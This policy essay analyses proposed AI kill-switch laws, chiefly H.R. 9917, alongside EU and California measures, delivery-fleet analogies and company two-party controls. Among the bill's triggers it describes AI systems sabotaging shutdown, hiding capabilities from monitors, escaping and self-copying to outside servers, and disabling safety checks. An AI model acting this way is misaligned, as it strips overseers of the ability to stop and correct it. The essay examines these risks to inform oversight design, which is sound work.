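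False stops also cause problems. A stop made right at a threshold of 0.1% would be unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000, and a city would not put up with vehicles halting in traffic that often. People also tend to disable safeguards that interrupt them too much. On Deepwater Horizon, technicians had silenced some gas detectors because false alarms woke sleeping crew. The crew had also bypassed an automatic power cut-off that caused unnecessary shutdowns. The chief electrician told investigators he had heard that it had been "in bypass for five years", according to the U.S. Coast Guard.

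Requiring a second approver would reduce false stops, but it would bring back the delay. The gentler stop orders described earlier are a better remedy. W falls when a vehicle pulls over instead of halting in traffic, so the company can tolerate many more false stops. If one operator makes far more stops than the others, a supervisor should review them afterwards without blocking new ones.

Operators also need practice. The U.S. Coast Guard found that Deepwater Horizon's fire drills took place at the same time on the same day every week, and that drilling staff did not have to attend. The crew had never practised responding to a blowout that forced them to abandon the rig. The delivery company could run unannounced drills in which a test vehicle develops a fault on a closed track and an operator has to stop it. Timing these drills, including some at 3 a.m., would show how long operators take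 to notice a danger and act.

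## Laws and bills on who may shut down an AI system

The delivery company can decide who may stop its vehicles. The decision is harder for a large AI model, because thousands of businesses may depend on it and its developer may lose a lot of money by turning it off. Lawmakers have therefore begun to consider whether a government should be able to order a shutdown, and who would have to agree to it.

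The table compares the main US instruments and one European power as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whose agreement is needed | Trigger | How long it lasts | Who can lift it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody's, but the Secretary must consult two officials | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | No limit | The Secretary or a federal appeals court | In a House committee |
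| AI Emergency Button Act (S. 5417 and a House bill) | The AI company | Nobody's outside the company | The company's own judgement | Presumably the company's choice | Presumably the company | Introduced; one senator blocked a fast-track vote |
| California order N-9-26 | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Recommendations were due on November 16 |
| June 2026 export order | US Commerce Department | Not the company's | An alleged security flaw | 18 days | The government | Lifted on June 30 |
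| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | The court's | An imminent catastrophic risk | Presumably for the court to set | Presumably the court | Anthropic is revising it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Nobody's | When "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | The Commission or the EU's courts | In force |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

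The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could go ahead even if both objected.

Requiring these officials to agree would help less than it might seem, because the President can dismiss all of them. A President who wanted to punish an AI company could therefore pressure every one of them. A judge would be a much more independent second approver.

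The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of covered incident had occurred:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
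4. Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers are broad in that three of the four don't require anyone to suffer harm. If a coding agent switched off a safety check without permission so that it could finish its task, that would seem to qualify. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over one such lapse. But the Secretary would make that judgement first, and a court would review it later.

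In another respect the triggers are narrow, because a credible warning is not enough. If intelligence officials learned that a model was likely to help cause a disaster next week, the Secretary would still have to wait for an incident. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the description of the graduated measures that the department should consider requiring companies to build.

The bill is a poor fit for the two episodes its sponsors cite as reasons for it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and claims the bill addresses the problems behind both. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill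 Into House Democratic* (2026), the breach began during such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

Lieu could reply that the agent left the test when it broke into another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a court might accept that argument. The Anthropic case would be harder to fit within the definition, since a model that is good at hacking or has a security flaw has not necessarily pursued a goal of its own or hidden anything from a monitor.

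### Which companies and systems the bill covers

H.R. 9917 applies to an AI system if its training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Read literally, the revenue test leaves out the newest models. If a company released a model in January 2027, it would have earned nothing from that model in 2026, so the model might not count until 2028. By then the company would probably have replaced it. The Secretary could fix this by rule, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

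A shutdown order would also apply only to the covered company. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may take several broad interventions by different owners. If the agent had copied itself to a rented server in another country, the copy would keep running even if the developer shut down every machine it controlled. Copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download would also keep running on other people's machines.

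### From incident to appeal

Under H.R. 9917, a company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it to the department. By comparison, OpenAI's own procedure gives its staff 30 minutes. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, but if a company took all 15 days, the government could do very little in a fast-moving emergency.

A company that receives an order must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify compliance independently, for example by inspecting the site.

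Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown on March 1. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the Secretary considers the request. If the company asks on March 3 and has heard nothing by March 8, the law treats the silence as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order, until April 30, to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. It does not have to ask the Secretary first, so it could petition on March 1 and ask the court to suspend the order while it reviews the case.

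If the company does nothing, the order continues indefinitely, because the introduced text sets no end date and requires no periodic renewal. By contrast, the National Emergencies Act requires a president to publish a renewal each year to keep an emergency in effect. The text also includes no procedure for lifting an order after the danger has passed. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the text sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

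### Penalties for refusing

A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue from the model. But a company that earns more than $20 million a day from its model, or $7.3 billion a year, would lose less money by paying the fine than by shutting the model down completely. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be much riskier to ignore.

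The bill also does not treat a failure to comply as a violation if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and a software fault kept the model running for a week after the company activated the kill switch, the company would apparently owe nothing as long as it then fixed the fault. Some allowance for honest faults is reasonable, particularly since TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes that developers may find a kill switch hard to build. But this allowance gives companies only a weak incentive to test the switch beforehand, and the bill does not require drills.

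The timetable adds to the difficulty, because companies might have to build a shutdown capability before they see the government's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. The department must require companies to have the capability within 90 days of enactment, but it has 180 days to publish the standards.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's description of its terms matched the text as introduced. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though his party will control the House by then.

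### Leaving the switch with the company

The AI Emergency Button Act, S. 5417, from Republican Senator John Kennedy, takes a different approach. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected.

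Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further. Paul's objection ended only the fast-track attempt, but the bill's prospects were already poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day before that senators expected none of the AI bills before them to advance.

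Representative Thomas Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

Kennedy's approach removes the risk that an official will shut down a company's model for political reasons, and it leaves the decision to the people who know the system best and can act soonest. But a company might lose millions of dollars by using the switch and would not benefit from preventing most of the harm. This law would help most when a company wants to stop its model but can't, and least when the company is able to stop it but unwilling.

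### California and the United Kingdom

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued executive order N-9-26, requesting recommendations on independent oversight of AI companies and on a kill switch. His announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), names four advisers and lists proposals under consideration. One would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most capable models. Another would place independent third parties inside the companies to verify their safety frameworks and evaluations.

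The order gives no one the power to shut down a model, and a requirement to build a shutoff would not settle who could use it. The embedded outsiders might help with that, because they already work inside the company and could tell state officials within minutes whether a shutdown was necessary. Officials would otherwise have to rely on a report they read two weeks later.

Congress could limit what California does next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The ban might cover embedded third parties, though it would not clearly cover a kill switch. One of the sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed.

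In the United Kingdom, a proposed amendment would have created a power over data centres, subject to review by the High Court, but the government rejected a kill switch. An order to a data centre can stop a model when an order to its developer might fail because the developer is abroad or refuses to cooperate. It would also cut off every other customer whose work runs in the same building.

### The June export order as a shutdown power

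The Commerce Department's June 12 order was an export control, but it worked as a shutdown because it led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. Lieu's office says Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" and presents H.R. 9917 as a clearer replacement.

The export order was fast, and no other official body had to approve it first. But export law gives a company few ways to object. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on civilian exports, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the statute, but those arguments are harder to win than a claim that the agency misread the evidence. Under H.R. 9917, the company could at least go to an appeals court, and the bill defines what can trigger an order.

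This is a good argument for a dedicated law, because officials without a suitable power may stretch one with fewer safeguards. But H.R. 9917 would leave the export power in place. If an incident did not meet the bill's definition, or if officials wanted to avoid the appeals court, Commerce could issue another export order, much as South Africa's government turned to its disaster law. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new law the only way to order a domestic AI shutdown, or apply the same safeguards to export orders that have that effect.

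### European powers over models and their outputs

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. These powers have applied since August 2026. They are better suited to a dispute over a dangerous product than to an emergency that develops within hours.

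The Act's only rule requiring two people to agree, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, not shutdown. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, for example, a guard could not remove the visitor until two people had each confirmed the match. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone that recognises its owner.

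The most valuable word in the rule is "separately", because it should exclude the primed checks that nurses usually made. But the Act's preamble allows both people to work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. It also suggests that automatic entries in the system's log may be enough to record the two checks, although these entries can show only that two people clicked "confirm", not that either looked carefully.

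The two-person requirement does not apply, however, in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could remove the protection where people need it most, because police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems and a wrong match can lead to an arrest. The argument for the exception is that a suspect may leave a railway station before a second officer looks at the picture.

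The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027, along with the Act's other duties for this class of high-risk systems.

Article 14(5) governs acting on a system's output, not who may turn the system off. Another part of Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means, and does not require a second person to agree. This combination is sensible because a wrongful arrest is usually worse than a camera system being off for ten minutes.

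### The case for one fast decision-maker

Letting one official decide is attractive because software can spread much faster than officials can meet. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself to a new server every ten minutes, and each copy does the same. After an hour there are 64 copies. If the Secretary of Homeland Security needs two hours to consult two other departments, there are 4,096 by the time the consultation ends.

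A single decision-maker, as in H.R. 9917, is also easier to hold responsible because it is clear who issued an order. When three officials have to agree, each can later blame the others for a delay.

The bill's supporters argue that no law currently guarantees that anybody can stop a malfunctioning model. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is little evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control that capability.

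Removing signatures saves little time if the decision-maker doesn't know what to shut down. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an order requires finding where the incident originates, choosing the least disruptive way to halt it, reaching whoever controls that mechanism, and checking that it worked. A cabinet secretary will usually depend on the company for the first two. In most emergencies, therefore, an engineer on duty at the company or its cloud provider will be the fastest competent decision-maker, and a government order will matter mainly when the company refuses to act or fails to see the danger.

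The government could also act first and get approval afterwards. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise foreign intelligence surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance must end if the court refuses. An AI law could similarly let the Secretary order a shutdown without anyone else's approval, and the order would lapse after three days unless a judge extended it.

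Suppose a wrongful order would otherwise last 18 days, as long as the June restrictions. If judges wrongly extended half of these orders to 18 days, the average would be 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 days. If they wrongly extended only one in ten, it would be 4.5 days. A judge might also end a justified shutdown too early, but the greater danger may be that judges almost always defer to the government, since the surveillance court has historically refused very few applications.

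### Political abuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company that criticised it, or to help a rival. The risk is greater because outsiders struggle to judge whether an AI emergency is real, as in the June dispute over Anthropic's models.

H.R. 9917 could also be abused more subtly. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident or of a violation of the law or the system's terms of service, and an emergency order could include such a suspension. After a real incident, a Secretary might add the accounts of a newspaper or an opposition campaign to the order. This would be much less conspicuous than a shutdown affecting millions of people, and the right to appeal belongs to the company, which might not sue over one customer.

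As safeguards, the bill requires that the order be proportionate to the incident and that Congress receive a report, and it allows the appeals court to strike the order down. But it would exempt the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. This would protect trade secrets and details of security flaws, while making it harder for journalists to discover that an emergency was exaggerated.

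Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, offers stronger protection. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic might itself receive an order blocking its models, so it has an interest in making such orders hard to obtain.

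The court requirement need not cause much delay, because federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side. These orders normally expire within 14 days unless the judge extends them. The requirement for an imminent catastrophe is a more serious obstacle. If a model were secretly copying its weights to outside servers, the government might have good reason to stop it and still be unable to prove that a catastrophe was close.

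### Collateral outages

Shutting down a widely used model harms people who have nothing to do with the incident. Suppose the delivery company's dispatch agent runs on a model that the Secretary orders offline at 8 a.m. The company is far too small to be a covered entity, so it has no right to appeal. Its vehicles might continue safely under their own software, but nobody would assign their routes. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity.

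Under H.R. 9917's thresholds of $100 million and $500 million, hardly any makers of medical software would have to build a kill switch. But shutting down a covered model would also disable any medical software that relied on it, so Senator Paul's question about prescriptions still applies.

A shutdown need not be total. Under the bill, the department would consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one capability, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. If a new model began attacking computer networks, its developer could stop it from running code but still let it answer questions. Moving users to an earlier version would probably prevent most of the disruption, if that version did not have the same fault.

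The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but its section on emergency orders has no such requirement. Proportionality may cover this risk in practice, but it would be safer to require the Secretary to explain, in every order for a full shutdown, why a narrower measure would not work.

Customers can also protect themselves. The delivery company could keep a second dispatch system from another supplier and switch to it for an hour every month to check that it works. It should also ask whether both suppliers rely on the same underlying model.

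### A shutdown channel that attackers could use

An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could do enormous damage without defeating the model's other defences. The strength of this objection depends on where the switch is. Under H.R. 9917, the company would hold the switch and its staff would carry out orders from the Secretary, so an attacker would have to forge a convincing order or break into the company's own controls.

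Forgery is the easier of these to prevent. A company could agree beforehand on how to authenticate an order, for instance with a digital signature and a call back to a number it already holds. This might add five minutes. The bill does not require any such checks, and a fake order during a real crisis might well succeed, because staff would be frightened and the penalty for refusing is $20 million a day.

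AI companies can already turn off their own servers, so the danger exists even without a law requiring this ability. Such a law could increase the danger if a company responded by connecting all its data centres to one new control panel. Nitzberg's idea of chips that need regular messages from the authorities would be more dangerous still, because one stolen key could affect many companies at once.

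As with the delivery fleet, the requirement could depend on how much is being shut down. One engineer should be able to disconnect an agent or a single cluster of machines, while turning off the model for every customer could require two people who are both on duty.

The system itself might also interfere with its shutdown mechanism. H.R. 9917 treats interference with a shutdown instruction as a covered incident, which lets the Secretary order further action, but another order sent through the same broken channel would achieve nothing. At least one way of stopping the system should therefore not depend on any software the system can change. For example, a person at the data centre could cut the power.

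### Two-party approval inside AI companies

AI developers have published some of their own rules on multi-party authorization, mostly to prevent the theft of model weights. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic recommended that nobody at a leading AI company have permanent access to its most critical systems. An employee who needed access would have to give a colleague a business reason, and the access would last for a limited time. When Anthropic strengthened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 controls.

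According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company's employees need approval from more than one person to reach the storage that holds model weights, and their access expires unless they renew it.

These rules are sound and combine a second approver with a time limit, but the NSA audit showed that an organisation's own description is weak evidence of how well such rules work. An outside tester could check the rules by trying to copy a dummy weights file with only one approval.

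The published rules also leave open who can stop a model. Two-party control of weights prevents an employee from taking a model out of the company alone, but in an emergency one employee must be able to shut the model down at once. These requirements can conflict if a company requires a second approval for every change to its live systems, because turning off a model is such a change. An engineer who saw an agent attacking another company at night might then have to wake a colleague to approve the shutdown.

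A company can avoid this by approving a small set of stop commands in advance and letting any engineer on duty use them. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, but not to decide which employees may do so or to keep one of them on duty at all times.
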